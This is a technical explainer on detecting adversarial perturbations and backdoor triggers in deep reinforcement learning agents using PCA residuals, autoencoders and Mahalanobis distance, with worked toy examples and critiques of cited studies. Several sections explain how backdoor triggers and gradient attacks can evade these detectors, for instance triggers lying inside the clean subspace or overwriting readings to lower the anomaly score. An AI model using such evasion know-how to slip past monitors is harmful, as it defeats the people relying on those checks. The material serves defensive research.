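# Detecting adversarial observations in deep reinforcement learning with principal component analysis and reconstruction error

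## Perturbed observations and what a detector has to do

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose those actions. Small, deliberate changes to the network's inputs, or observations, can make it choose badly. Adversarial observation detection means noticing such changes while the agent runs. One family of detectors learns what ordinary inputs look like and treats a poor fit as a sign of tampering. Its two main tools are principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, and the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input.

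### The agent and the attack

Many times a second, a self-driving car receives an observation, which is a list of sensor readings: GPS position, heading, speed, wheel rotation, and distances to nearby obstacles. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns an observation into an action such as steering or braking. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, perhaps small and positive for progress and large and negative for a crash. An episode is one drive, from the start to arrival or collision. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

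An agent's observations can be wrong because of ordinary sensor error or because an attacker has chosen the errors that do the most harm. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this setting. When the environment is in state *s*, the attacker shows the agent an altered version, ν(*s*), and the policy uses it to pick an action. The environment's next state still depends on the true state *s*. For example, a car with a wrong GPS position may plan a route that makes sense for that position but drives it into a wall. The attacker changes only what the agent observes, so all the damage comes through the agent's own actions. In a three-state toy problem, the policy that is optimal without an attacker gets no reward once an attacker swaps the observations, which is worse than acting at random.

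A detector in this setting has no access to the clean observation *s*, so it can't check for a perturbation by subtracting *s* from the observation it receives. It has to classify that observation using only data from earlier clean observations.

The problem would be trivial if an attacker could change everything, so researchers limit the size of the perturbation, which is the difference between the altered observation and the true one. They require its norm to be at most some number ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single reading may change by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. The ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker can concentrate the whole change in a few readings.

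Two attacks recur throughout this literature, and both follow the gradient of a loss, meaning the direction in which the network's error grows fastest as its input changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every input number up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

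Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and projects the result back into the allowed set after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on image classifiers from many random starting points and reached similar losses, so they regard it as about the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

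Both methods come from image classification, where the loss compares the network's answer with a correct label. A driving agent has no such label. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, instead assumed that the trained policy's preferred action is the right one and perturbed the input to make that action less likely. They tested this on four Atari games. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more, although storing the image in the usual 8 bits per pixel erases a change that small. In Pong, the best perturbation under an ℓ1 budget drew a fake ball below the real one.

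Such tiny changes work because they add up. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if every input to a linear function moves by ε in the harmful direction, the output moves by ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of their weights. The Atari policies read four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. At ε = 0.001, a single weighted sum over all of them could therefore shift by about 28 times the size of an average weight. Checking each reading separately would not reveal the change. A detector has to check whether the readings still relate to one another as they do in normal operation.

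### Honest policies and planted triggers

The attacks so far exploit weaknesses that a policy acquired by accident during training, but a backdoored policy has a weakness that somebody put there deliberately. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored policy as one that behaves approximately like a clean policy on ordinary inputs and approximately as the attacker wants on inputs that contain the trigger. The trigger can be a 3-by-3 patch of pixels in the corner of the screen or a pattern spread over several time steps.

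The danger arises when people use policies that they did not train. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that control mobile phone networks. Operators may buy these programs ready-made from outside vendors. In the car example, a supplier might deliver a policy that drives perfectly until two sensor readings take a particular pair of values, and then brakes hard on the motorway.

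At run time, both gradient-based and backdoor attacks make the policy act on an altered observation while the environment moves on from the true state, so the same detector can be applied to both. They differ in what the attacker can choose. Someone attacking a cleanly trained policy has to find a perturbation direction that fools it, and FGSM computes a new one for every observation. Someone planting a backdoor picks the trigger first and then trains the policy to respond to it, so the trigger need not follow a gradient or be small, and it can look ordinary. A good detection rate on one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence about the other.

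### Why not just train a tougher policy?

Robust training is the obvious alternative to detection. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem of choosing the weights that minimise the average loss when the attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input. This has been hard to apply to reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that mixing attacked states into training makes it unstable in most environments, or gives little protection against strong attacks. They cite an earlier attempt on Pong that raised the score under attack from −21 to only −5, on a scale from −21 to +21. Their own method, which penalises the policy for changing its actions when its observations change slightly, does much better. But they also prove that against the strongest attacker there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

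Two surveys, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025), list detection as a defence alongside adversarial training. Detection is attractive mainly because it leaves the policy unchanged. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen et al., 2022) puts a detector in front of already trained policies for simulated robots. With no attack on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, one such policy with its detector scored 7,634, while a policy that other researchers had trained against an attacker scored 6,294.

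The detector also needs no examples of attacks. Xiong and colleagues trained theirs only on observations from attack-free runs, which matters because a physical robot under attack can fall over and break things. Their denoiser, a second network that repairs suspicious observations, does need attacked examples, which they made offline by perturbing recorded data. Retraining the policy may not be an option when a vendor supplies it as a sealed file. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bharti, Zhang and colleagues assume a defender who lacks the resources to retrain and instead filters the policy's observations.

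Raising an alarm does not fix anything by itself, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both the detector and the policy.

### The assumption underneath

A detector is useful only if clean and attacked observations look different to it. PCA detectors assume that clean observations vary along a few directions and that perturbations add variation outside them.

The first half of the guess has some practical and theoretical support. A car's speed, wheel rotation and change in GPS position carry nearly the same information, so the three readings change almost in step. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, prove that the states an idealised agent reaches over a short time concentrate around a surface with at most 2*d* + 1 dimensions, where *d* is the number of separate controls. A car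 with two controls, steering and acceleration, would have a bound of five, whether its state is described by 20 numbers or 200. The proof assumes a world without randomness and an extremely wide two-layer network, but in four simulated robot tasks the dimension they estimated from recorded states also stayed below the bound.

However, their surface is local and curved, while PCA fits a flat subspace. The wall of a cylinder has only two dimensions, but no plane contains it, so PCA would need all three directions to describe it. Over a long and varied drive, the clean subspace, which is the span of the directions that PCA keeps, could grow to many more than five dimensions. With images it can be larger still. When *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) re-examined the filter of Bharti and colleagues, the version that preserved the agent's performance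 kept 20,000 dimensions.

How much a perturbation raises the reconstruction error depends on its direction. Uddin and colleagues work with observations of 160 numbers and keep 20 directions, so a perturbation in a random direction would have, on average, seven eighths of its squared length in the 140 directions left out. This suggests that random perturbations should be detectable, and Goodfellow and colleagues likewise describe adversarial inputs as points with low probability under the data. But FGSM chooses its direction from the policy's sensitivities, and a policy may well be most sensitive to the readings that vary most in normal driving, which are the ones the 20 directions tend to capture.

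The assumption that tampering falls outside the clean subspace can fail. In one set of backdoor experiments, Uddin and colleagues made it true by removing the part of each trigger that lay inside that subspace, and their detector then separated triggered from clean observations almost perfectly. When they applied the same triggers in full, the detector did little better than chance on three of the four attacks. The 2024 re-examination found the same weakness using a trigger made to resemble ordinary observations, which lay inside the clean subspace and passed through the filter to the policy.

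### From clean runs to an alarm

The detectors share one pipeline, whichever model sits in the middle.

1. **Collect.** The defender records clean rollouts, which are runs of the agent in an environment known to be free of attack. Uddin and colleagues suggest a closed test cell and use 2,048 recorded observations. This works even with a backdoored policy, because it behaves normally as long as nobody shows it the trigger.
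2. **Fit.** PCA or an autoencoder learns the structure of those observations.
3. **Score.** Each new observation gets a number for how badly it fits. For PCA this is the length of the residual, the part of the observation outside the clean subspace once one has subtracted the mean. For an autoencoder it is the distance between the input and its reconstruction; Xiong and colleagues take the largest error on any single reading.
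4. **Compare.** A score above a threshold raises an alarm. The defender sets the threshold from clean scores alone, for instance at their 99th percentile, so that about one clean observation in a hundred exceeds it.
5. **Respond.** The car might slow down and hand control to a human.

Detectors differ most in how they respond. Xiong and colleagues replace the observation with the denoiser's repaired version only after an alarm. Uddin and colleagues give the policy the projected observation at every step and use the alarm to alert the operator. Yu and colleagues apply a similar scheme to the policy's output. They score its action probabilities against statistics from clean runs and substitute a safer action only after several high scores in a row.

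Speed is seldom the obstacle for PCA. With 160 readings and 20 directions, projecting an observation and reconstructing it takes about 6,400 multiplications.

### Counting the errors

Suppose somebody tests a detector on 1,000 observations from the car, of which an attacker has altered 100. The figures are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 18 | 882 | 900 |

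The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean observations that trigger an alarm, here 18 of 900, or 2%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacked observations that trigger no alarm, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that come from attacked observations, here 90 of 108, or 83%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of attacks caught. It equals twice the number of genuine alarms, divided by that same number plus the false alarms and missed attacks: 180 / (180 + 18 + 10) = 0.87. Accuracy, the share of all observations the detector classifies correctly, is 97.2%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 90%. On a run with no attack, accuracy is one minus the FPR. Xiong and colleagues report accuracy for these runs, and F1 and FNR for runs under attack.

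Precision, F1 and accuracy all depend on how common attacks are. If one observation in a thousand were attacked, the same FPR and FNR would give a precision of about 4%, because false alarms would far outnumber correct detections.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on that mix or on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked observation scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Computing the AUROC exactly requires the scores, but the table is enough for a rough estimate if we treat an alarm as a high score and no alarm as a low one. The attacked observation then scores higher with probability 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882, the two tie with probability 0.116, and the AUROC is 0.882 + 0.058 = 0.94. A car on the road has to use one particular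 threshold, though, and the AUROC does not give the FPR or the FNR at that threshold.

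## Scoring an observation by its PCA residual

Suppose the car had only three readings: its speed according to GPS, its speed according to the wheel sensors, and the distance to the vehicle in front. On clean drives, the two speeds match except for a little sensor noise, while the distance varies independently. If an attacker raises the GPS speed slightly, each reading is still within its normal range, but the two speeds no longer match. The PCA residual measures this kind of mismatch.

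### From clean data to a score

Uddin and colleagues give the calculation in its standard form. The defender starts with *n* clean observations of *D* readings each, computes their mean μ and subtracts it from all of them. Side by side, the centred observations form a matrix *S* with *D* rows and *n* columns. A singular value decomposition (SVD) factors this matrix into three:

S = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U, u₁, u₂, …, are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of observations. Σ contains the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the variance of the clean data along uᵢ is λᵢ = σᵢ²/*n*. The detector does not use V, which only describes the individual clean observations.

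The first *d* directions span the clean subspace. If U_d is the matrix of those *d* columns, a new observation *s* has the reconstruction ŝ and the score ρ:

ŝ = μ + U_d U_dᵀ (s − μ)

ρ(s) = ‖s − ŝ‖

The detector measures how far the centred observation extends along each of the *d* kept directions, rebuilds the centred observation from those *d* numbers, and adds the mean back to get ŝ. The score is the length of the residual, *s* − ŝ. No other flat subspace with *d* dimensions leaves a smaller total squared residual on the clean data. The average squared residual of a clean observation is λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D, the sum of the variances in the discarded directions.

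Bharti and colleagues get their directions from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which is equivalent except that they skip the centring because their theory assumes a mean of zero. Readings with a large mean need centring. Without it, the first direction mostly points from zero towards the average observation, which uses up one of the *d* directions.

### Three perturbations of equal length

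For the car with three readings, we can choose units in which the mean is zero and the clean data has variance 4 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, where both speeds change together; 1 along (0, 0, 1), the distance; and 0.01 along (1, −1, 0)/√2, where the speeds differ. The defender keeps the first two directions (*d* = 2) and discards the third.

The observation (1.3, 0.7, 0.5) extends 2/√2 = 1.41 along the first direction and 0.5 along the second. Rebuilding the observation from those two numbers gives (1, 1, 0.5), so the residual is (0.3, −0.3, 0) and the score is 0.424.

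If the clean readings are Gaussian, a clean score is the absolute value of a zero-mean normal variable with standard deviation 0.1. Such a variable lies more than 2.576 standard deviations from zero 1% of the time, so a threshold of about 0.258 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. The score of 0.424 is above this threshold.

Now an attacker adds a perturbation δ. Projection is linear, so the part of δ outside the clean subspace simply adds to the clean residual, and the part inside has no effect on the score. The off-subspace fraction expresses how much of the perturbation counts:

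η(δ) = ‖(I − U_d U_dᵀ) δ‖ / ‖δ‖

η is a ratio of lengths, although Uddin and colleagues call it an energy fraction. Energy usually means squared length, and by that definition the energy fraction is η². The three perturbations below all have length 0.424.

| Perturbation | Off-subspace fraction | Shift outside the subspace | Missed at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.3, 0) | 1 | 0.424 | about 5% |
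| (0.424, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.300 | about 34% |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 99% |

In the top row, the attacker pushes the speeds apart. The signed residual is then normally distributed with mean 0.424 and standard deviation 0.1. The threshold is 1.67 standard deviations below that mean, so about 5% of attacked observations fall below it and go undetected. Changing the GPS speed alone puts the mean only 0.42 standard deviations above the threshold. When both speeds rise together, the score has the same distribution as with no attack, so the detector still raises an alarm 1% of the time.

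Which row describes an FGSM attack depends on the policy. If the policy effectively averages the two speeds, raising either one changes its action in the same direction, so FGSM raises both or lowers both. The resulting perturbation, for instance (ε, ε, ε), lies entirely inside the clean subspace. If the policy responds to the difference between the speeds, FGSM moves them apart and the off-subspace fraction is 0.82. With the same ε and clean data, an FGSM attack can therefore be undetectable or fairly easy to detect.

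### How many directions to keep

A common rule is to keep the fewest directions that explain at least a chosen share of the variance in the clean data. In the example, the total variance is 5.01. The first direction explains 80% of it, and the first two together explain 99.8%. With a threshold of 95% we would keep two directions, and with 75% only one.

Another approach is to cut at a gap between the singular values. Uddin and colleagues choose the *d* that maximises σ_d − σ_{d+1}. The singular values in the example are in the proportion 2 : 1 : 0.1, so the differences are in the proportion 1 : 0.9, and the rule keeps one direction. Bharti and colleagues instead cut just before the first major dip in the logarithms of the singular values. Differences between logarithms depend only on the ratios of the values, which are 2 and 10 here, so this rule keeps two directions.

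This small difference in the rule determines whether the detector works. With *d* = 1, the residual includes the distance to the vehicle in front. That distance has a variance of 1 on clean observations, compared with 0.01 for the speed disagreement, so the 1% threshold rises from 0.258 to about 2.58. The detector then misses about 99% of the perturbations that push the speeds apart, up from 5%. With *d* = 3, PCA discards nothing, so every residual is zero.

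Discarding many directions makes the detector somewhat less sensitive even if each has low variance, because their noise adds up. If the detector discarded 140 directions with variance 0.01 each instead of one, a perturbation would need an off-subspace part about 0.65 long, rather than 0.258, to be caught half the time at a 1% FPR.

In practice, the choice of *d* varies widely. Uddin and colleagues fix *d* at 20 of 160 in their experiments instead of applying their gap rule. Bharti and colleagues keep every direction whose variance is at least 10⁻¹⁰. That leaves 24 of 32 directions in the Atari game Boxing, where the agent reads bytes of the console's memory, and about 20,000 of 28,224 in Breakout, where it reads pixels. When they tried other values, the agent's score under attack fell if *d* was too small, because projection removed information that the policy needed, or too large, because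 projection no longer removed the trigger.

Uddin and colleagues varied *d* from 4 to 80 and found that the agent's return after projection was stable from about 10 upwards. Over that range the discarded variance fell from 42.5 to 0.69, out of a total of about 160. However, the experimenters had confined the triggers in these runs to the discarded directions, so the stability at large *d* does not show what happens when a larger subspace includes a trigger.

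The amount of clean data also limits *d*, because *n* centred observations span at most *n* − 1 directions. Uddin and colleagues report full recovery of the return at *d* = 20 with *n* as low as 8, but eight single observations would determine only seven of the twenty directions and leave the rest arbitrary. They describe *n* sometimes as a number of states and sometimes as a number of episodes. Eight of their 50-step episodes would provide 400 observations, which would make the result much less surprising.

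### Bharti's filter and its guarantee

The projection was first used in this literature to repair backdoored policies. Bharti and colleagues give the policy ŝ in place of *s* at every step, without computing a score or raising an alarm. Their central assumption is that the attacker can add triggers only in the directions the projection discards. Under this assumption, the projection removes the trigger exactly, even if the trigger depends on everything that has happened so far.

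Both of their test triggers fit this assumption well. In Boxing, the trigger takes a byte that is always zero in clean play and sets it to 255. In Breakout, the trigger is a 6-by-6-pixel square at the top left of the arena. Given enough clean samples, the filtered policy scored as well with the trigger as the unfiltered policy did without it. This took at most 24 samples in Boxing and tens of thousands in Breakout.

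The disguised trigger that got past this filter in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* was a brick missing from Breakout's wall, at a place where the game's mechanics would practically never remove one. Bricks often disappear in clean play, so their pixels vary a lot, and any subspace that preserves the picture of the game also preserves a missing brick. Trying values of *d* up to 28,000 made little difference, because PCA captures linear relations between pixels and the game's rules are not a linear relation. At this size, the filter also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

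Bharti and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss that remains after filtering. Let γ be the discount factor, which means that a reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. Let V* be the best expected discounted return without an attack, and V the return of the filtered policy under attack. With high probability,

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

Here L is a constant such that moving an observation by a distance *x* changes the policy's action probabilities by at most L*x* in total. In this formula, ε is the error from estimating the subspace with finite data, not the size of a perturbation.

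In the proof, projection cancels the trigger, so apart from ε the only loss comes from the policy acting on slightly simplified observations. The part removed has an average length of at most the square root in the formula, so the action probabilities change on average by at most L times that square root. With rewards between 0 and 1, a wrong action can reduce the return by at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return. Summing over the discounted steps gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

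Bharti and colleagues give a toy example in which one triggered step loses almost all the available return, so assuming the maximum loss for every wrong action may not be too pessimistic. The agent collects a reward of 1 and then nothing more, whereas the other action would have earned γ/(1 − γ), or 99 at a discount of 0.99.

At that discount, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, while the return cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if L times the square root is below 0.01. In the three-reading example the square root is 0.1, so L would have to be below 0.1.

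Uddin and colleagues adopt the bound for their radio-network agent, with a discount of 0.99. Even at *d* = 80, where they discard a variance of only 0.69, the bound's first term is about 8,300 L. It falls under 100 only if L is below about 0.012. A policy that smooth could change the probability of an action by at most about 11 percentage points between two typical observations, so it would hardly react to the radio network. Their agent is also a Q-network, which estimates the value of each action. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, its choice jumps at some boundary and no finite L exists.

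The bound is much tighter for the directions that Bharti and colleagues discarded. In Boxing they discarded eight, each with a variance below 10⁻¹⁰, and at a discount of 0.99 the first term would be under 0.3 L. The theorem is therefore useful for directions in which clean observations almost never vary. It is of little use for a detector that discards small but ordinary variation, as a PCA detector with *d* = 20 does. It also covers only the return after filtering, not false alarms or missed attacks.

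### The residual as an alarm in radio telemetry

In July 2026, Uddin and colleagues directly tested the residual as an alarm by adding a score and a threshold to the filter. Their agent monitors a mobile network through eight measurements, including data rates, error rates and signal strength, over the last 20 time steps, so each observation contains 160 numbers. It chooses between two actions, maintaining the quality of service or degrading it. The data come from 16,482 recorded windows of telemetry.

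The backdoor trigger rewrites the window so that the connection looks bad, with lower data rates and higher error rates, and the backdoored policy responds with the harmful action. Four published attacks plant this trigger in different ways. TrojDRL shows it throughout half of the training episodes and rewards the harmful action. SleeperNets inserts it in one continuous stretch of an episode. BadRL inserts it only at the steps where the harmful action would do the most damage, and Q-Incept adds made-up experiences to the memory the agent learns from.

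The main experiment kept only the off-subspace part of this rewriting in both training and testing, and the AUROC was 0.98 to 1.00 across the four attacks. Projection restored essentially all the lost return. In one case, the attack lowered the mean return from 0.170 to −4.646, and projection brought it back to 0.167.

These figures show that the arithmetic works when η = 1. Even then, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can miss many attacks. If clean and attacked scores were both Gaussian with the same spread, it would miss about 28% of attacks at a 1% FPR. Those misses would not affect the agent, because it always acts on the projected observation, but the operator would not learn of the attacks.

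Another experiment applied the rewriting in full. The table lists the results for three of the attacks and the approximate share of the trigger's length that remains after projection, √(1 − η²).

| Attack | Off-subspace fraction | Trigger length left after projection | AUROC | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 0.62 | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.52 | 0.1% |
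| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.53 | 0.0% |

For BadRL, whose trigger touches only a few readings, the fraction was 98.5% and projection recovered all the lost return.

A random vector would have seven eighths of its squared length outside the subspace, so its residual would be about 94% as long as the vector itself. The triggers in the table are much closer to the clean subspace than that. This is unsurprising for a trigger that imitates a bad connection, because real connections also deteriorate at times, with data rates falling as errors rise. The clean subspace has to include such changes if the policy is to react to them.

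Uddin and colleagues conclude that the off-subspace fraction alone predicts recovery. The order of the four results fits this conclusion, but four results are not many, and the attacks also differ in how they trained the policy and how much harm they did. The numbers are also not very stable, since another comparison in the same paper, with the same kind of trigger and clean data, gives 7.5% recovery for SleeperNets instead of 22.1%. AUROC does not follow the fraction exactly, as TrojDRL has a lower fraction than Q-Incept but a marginally higher AUROC.

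Using the fraction to judge how well a defence covers a network, as the paper proposes, is also difficult in practice, because computing it requires the trigger, which the defender does not have. An operator can compute it for triggers that somebody has thought of, and learn which of those would get through.

### Why an attack can lower the score

For TrojDRL, the triggered windows had a lower average residual than the clean ones, even though an off-subspace fraction of 36% means that over a third of the trigger's length lies in directions that the detector measures.

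To see how this can happen, write *r* for the residual that the observation had before the attack and δ⊥ for the off-subspace part of the perturbation. The squared score after the attack is

‖r + δ⊥‖² = ‖r‖² + 2 r·δ⊥ + ‖δ⊥‖²

If the attacker adds the same δ every time, the middle term averages to zero because clean residuals do, so the mean squared score cannot fall. But a trigger that overwrites readings perturbs each observation differently, and the middle term can then be negative enough to outweigh the last term.

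In the three-reading car, suppose an attacker overwrites both speeds with −1. If the true observation was (1.1, 0.9, 0), the perturbation is (−2.1, −1.9, 0), and its off-subspace fraction is 0.05. That small part cancels the disagreement that sensor noise causes between the two speeds, so the score drops from 0.14 to zero. Every observation overwritten this way scores zero, while clean scores average about 0.08. The attacked observations fit the clean subspace better than real ones and always score lower, so the AUROC is 0.

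Uddin and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the poisoned windows have a smaller off-subspace component than clean ones. The inversion in their data was mild. With an AUROC of 0.53, a triggered window still scored higher than a clean one slightly more than half the time, which is compatible with a lower average if a few clean windows have very large residuals. A second alarm for suspiciously small residuals would catch the overwritten speeds in the car, but whether it would help against TrojDRL depends on the full spread of the scores, which can't be determined from the AUROC alone.

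A small neural network using features such as ratios between measurements separated the triggered windows from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 for all four attacks. Comparing it with the PCA residual is not fair, because the network learned from labelled examples of the trigger, which a defender would not normally have. But its success shows that the 160 numbers contained evidence of tampering and that a flat subspace was the wrong description of normal telemetry. An autoencoder, which can learn a curved surface from clean data alone, recovered most of the return in the same experiment.

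### Gradient-based perturbations

All the results so far concern backdoor triggers. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) tested the projection against gradient-based attacks on a simulated driving agent. The agent receives 25 numbers as input and chooses between changing lanes, changing speed and doing nothing. They fitted PCA to clean rollouts, attacked the agent with FGSM, and gave it the projected observations. Like Bharti and colleagues, they used PCA to repair observations rather than to detect attacks, so they reported no alarm rates.

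Projection helped much more in a merging task than in a highway driving task. On the highway, FGSM cut the mean reward from 30.63 to 5.87, and projection raised it to only 7.15, recovering about 5% of the loss. In the merging task, the reward fell from 11.93 to 2.90 and recovered to 8.07, or 57% of the loss. Adding a little random noise to the attacked observation worked almost as well, giving rewards of 6.57 on the highway and 7.85 in the merging task. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing a finely tuned perturbation in any way, rather than from removing its off-subspace part.

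The highway result may be poor because FGSM's perturbations lay mostly inside the clean subspace, or because the projection removed details that the policy needs in traffic. A run with projection and no attack would distinguish the two, but Mohan and colleagues do not report one. They got much better results, 18.38 and 11.49, by averaging three versions of each observation: one with added noise, one from an autoencoder and one from PCA. They suggest that the three methods compensate for each other's failures, but they did not test this.

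Surveys often cite a paper by Xiang and colleagues (2018) as a PCA detector for reinforcement learning. The agent in that paper finds its way across a 28-by-28 grid using Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each position. According to Wu and colleagues, the model learns the main features of normal path-planning data and detects attacks through projection errors, which would make it an early example of the residual score.

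Xiang and colleagues' method predicts where on the map an added obstacle would disrupt the agent's route. It describes each candidate point by four quantities, such as its distance from the original path and the angle it makes with the direction of the goal. A weighted sum of the four gives the estimated probability that an obstacle there would interfere, and the ten points with the highest values become the predicted adversarial examples. PCA only sets the four weights, and the calculation involves no clean subspace, reconstruction or residual. The reported precision of up to 70% is the share of predicted points that disrupted the route, not a detection rate for altered observations. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), another survey, more accurately describes the work as a model for predicting adversarial examples.

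## Applying PCA to the policy network's internal features

A defender can also fit a PCA detector to the policy network's features instead of to observations. These features, also called activations, are the intermediate numbers that the network computes in several layers between its input and output. The detector scores them in the same way as observations.

### Why tiny perturbations show up in the features

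The last layer of a policy network is usually linear. If *z* is the vector of features just before it, action *a* gets the score w_a · *z* + b_a, and the policy prefers the action with the highest score. Suppose that on the true observation, braking beats accelerating by a margin *m*. An attacker who wants the car to accelerate has to wipe out that margin. The scores depend on the observation only through *z*, so the features have to move by at least

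‖Δz‖ ≥ m / ‖w_brake − w_accelerate‖

With a margin of 2 and weight vectors that differ by a vector of length 0.5, the features must move by at least 4 to change the decision, however small the change to the observation is. Huang and colleagues' Atari perturbations with ε = 0.001, for example, have a total length of only 0.168. Ordinary movement in the game easily hides a residual that small, but by the last hidden layer the same perturbation must have grown enough to change the decision.

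Features are also easier to handle than pixels. A typical Atari network has 512 features before its output layer, and their covariance matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, compared with 398 million for the 28,224 pixel values. The network already computes the features to choose an action, so scoring them is the only extra computation.

The inequality guarantees that the features move, but not that they end up somewhere unusual. A car sometimes brakes and sometimes accelerates, so clean features vary a lot along the direction that separates the two. An attack that shifted the features from a typical braking position to a typical accelerating position would change the action, but the resulting features would look normal. Feature-space detection therefore depends on the attack overshooting the typical position or disturbing other features.

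A backdoor trigger also has to change the policy network's features to change its actions. The 2024 re-examination of Bharti and colleagues' filter found that a missing brick in Breakout, which had passed through the pixel filter, produced distinctive activations in the backdoored policy. But someone who plants a backdoor also shapes the network's features during training, so other backdoors may produce less distinctive activations. A defender cannot read the features at all if the vendor supplies a sealed program that returns only actions.

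### Two scores that both pass as PCA

Write t_i for how far the centred features extend along component *i*, and λ_i for the variance of clean features along it. In this notation, the squared PCA residual is

ρ² = t_{d+1}² + … + t_D²

Another score, which people also call PCA detection, uses only the components that the defender kept. It divides each squared coordinate by the variance there:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + t_d²/λ_d

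A large residual means the features no longer relate to one another in the usual way, while a large T means they still relate normally but have extreme values. Suppose there are only two components, with variances of 4 and 0.01 (standard deviations of 2 and 0.1), and the defender keeps the first.

| Coordinates (t₁, t₂) | T | Residual | Residual in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.05) | 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
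| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

With thresholds at three standard deviations, only T flags the top row and only the residual flags the bottom row. Because the two scores can disagree, papers that report results for "PCA" need to state which one they used.

The Mahalanobis distance covers both cases. With mean μ and covariance matrix C, it is

D(z)² = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) = t₁²/λ₁ + … + t_D²/λ_D

Both rows in the table have a Mahalanobis distance D of 5.02. D is sensitive to estimation error because it divides by every variance, including the smallest, which are the hardest to estimate. If a component's variance is 0.01 but the defender's estimate is 0.001, its contribution to D² is ten times too large. If there are fewer observations than features, some estimated variances are zero and C has no inverse. A common remedy is to apply PCA first and compute the distance using only the kept components,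 but this gives T again and discards the residual.

### One Gaussian per action

In *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zhang, Sun and colleagues use this reduced Mahalanobis distance in MDX, a detector they first described in 2021. They trained agents on six Atari games with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They then took 512 features from the network, reduced them to 50 with PCA, and fitted one Gaussian to the clean features for each action.

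Fitting a separate Gaussian to each action's features makes sense because the output layer can only distinguish actions whose features lie in different places. For example, along one component the braking features might cluster around −5 and the accelerating features around +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.1. Under this Gaussian, 0 is the most typical value, although clean observations almost never produce it. The residual would not expose it either, since PCA would keep a direction with so much variance. But the value is five standard deviations from the mean of each action's own Gaussian.

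The boundary between two actions usually runs through the gap between their clusters. An attacker who uses the smallest perturbation that changes the action will leave the features just past this boundary, where a detector that fits one Gaussian per action gives a high anomaly score. A larger perturbation could move the features into the other action's cluster and lower the score.

Splitting the data by action leaves less for each Gaussian. If an agent fires on 1% of 10,000 clean steps, the covariance for firing must be estimated from only 100 observations. That is too few for 512 features but barely workable for 50, whose covariance matrix has 1,275 distinct entries.

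MDX can use either an ordinary or a robust estimate of the covariance. A few outliers can inflate the ordinary estimate, which makes other unusual observations harder to detect. For example, adding a single value of 20 to 99 clean values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 raises the standard deviation to 2.2, so an observation of 4 is only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean instead of four. The standard robust method, the minimum covariance determinant, looks for the subset of observations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the most compact subset, and estimates the mean and covariance mainly from those observations.

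In clean rollouts, the odd observations mostly come from rare but legitimate moments, such as the start of a new level. Leaving them out of the estimate makes the Gaussian tighter and the detector more sensitive, but also makes a false alarm more likely the next time a new level starts. Whether to leave them out depends on how often such moments occur and how much harm a false alarm does.

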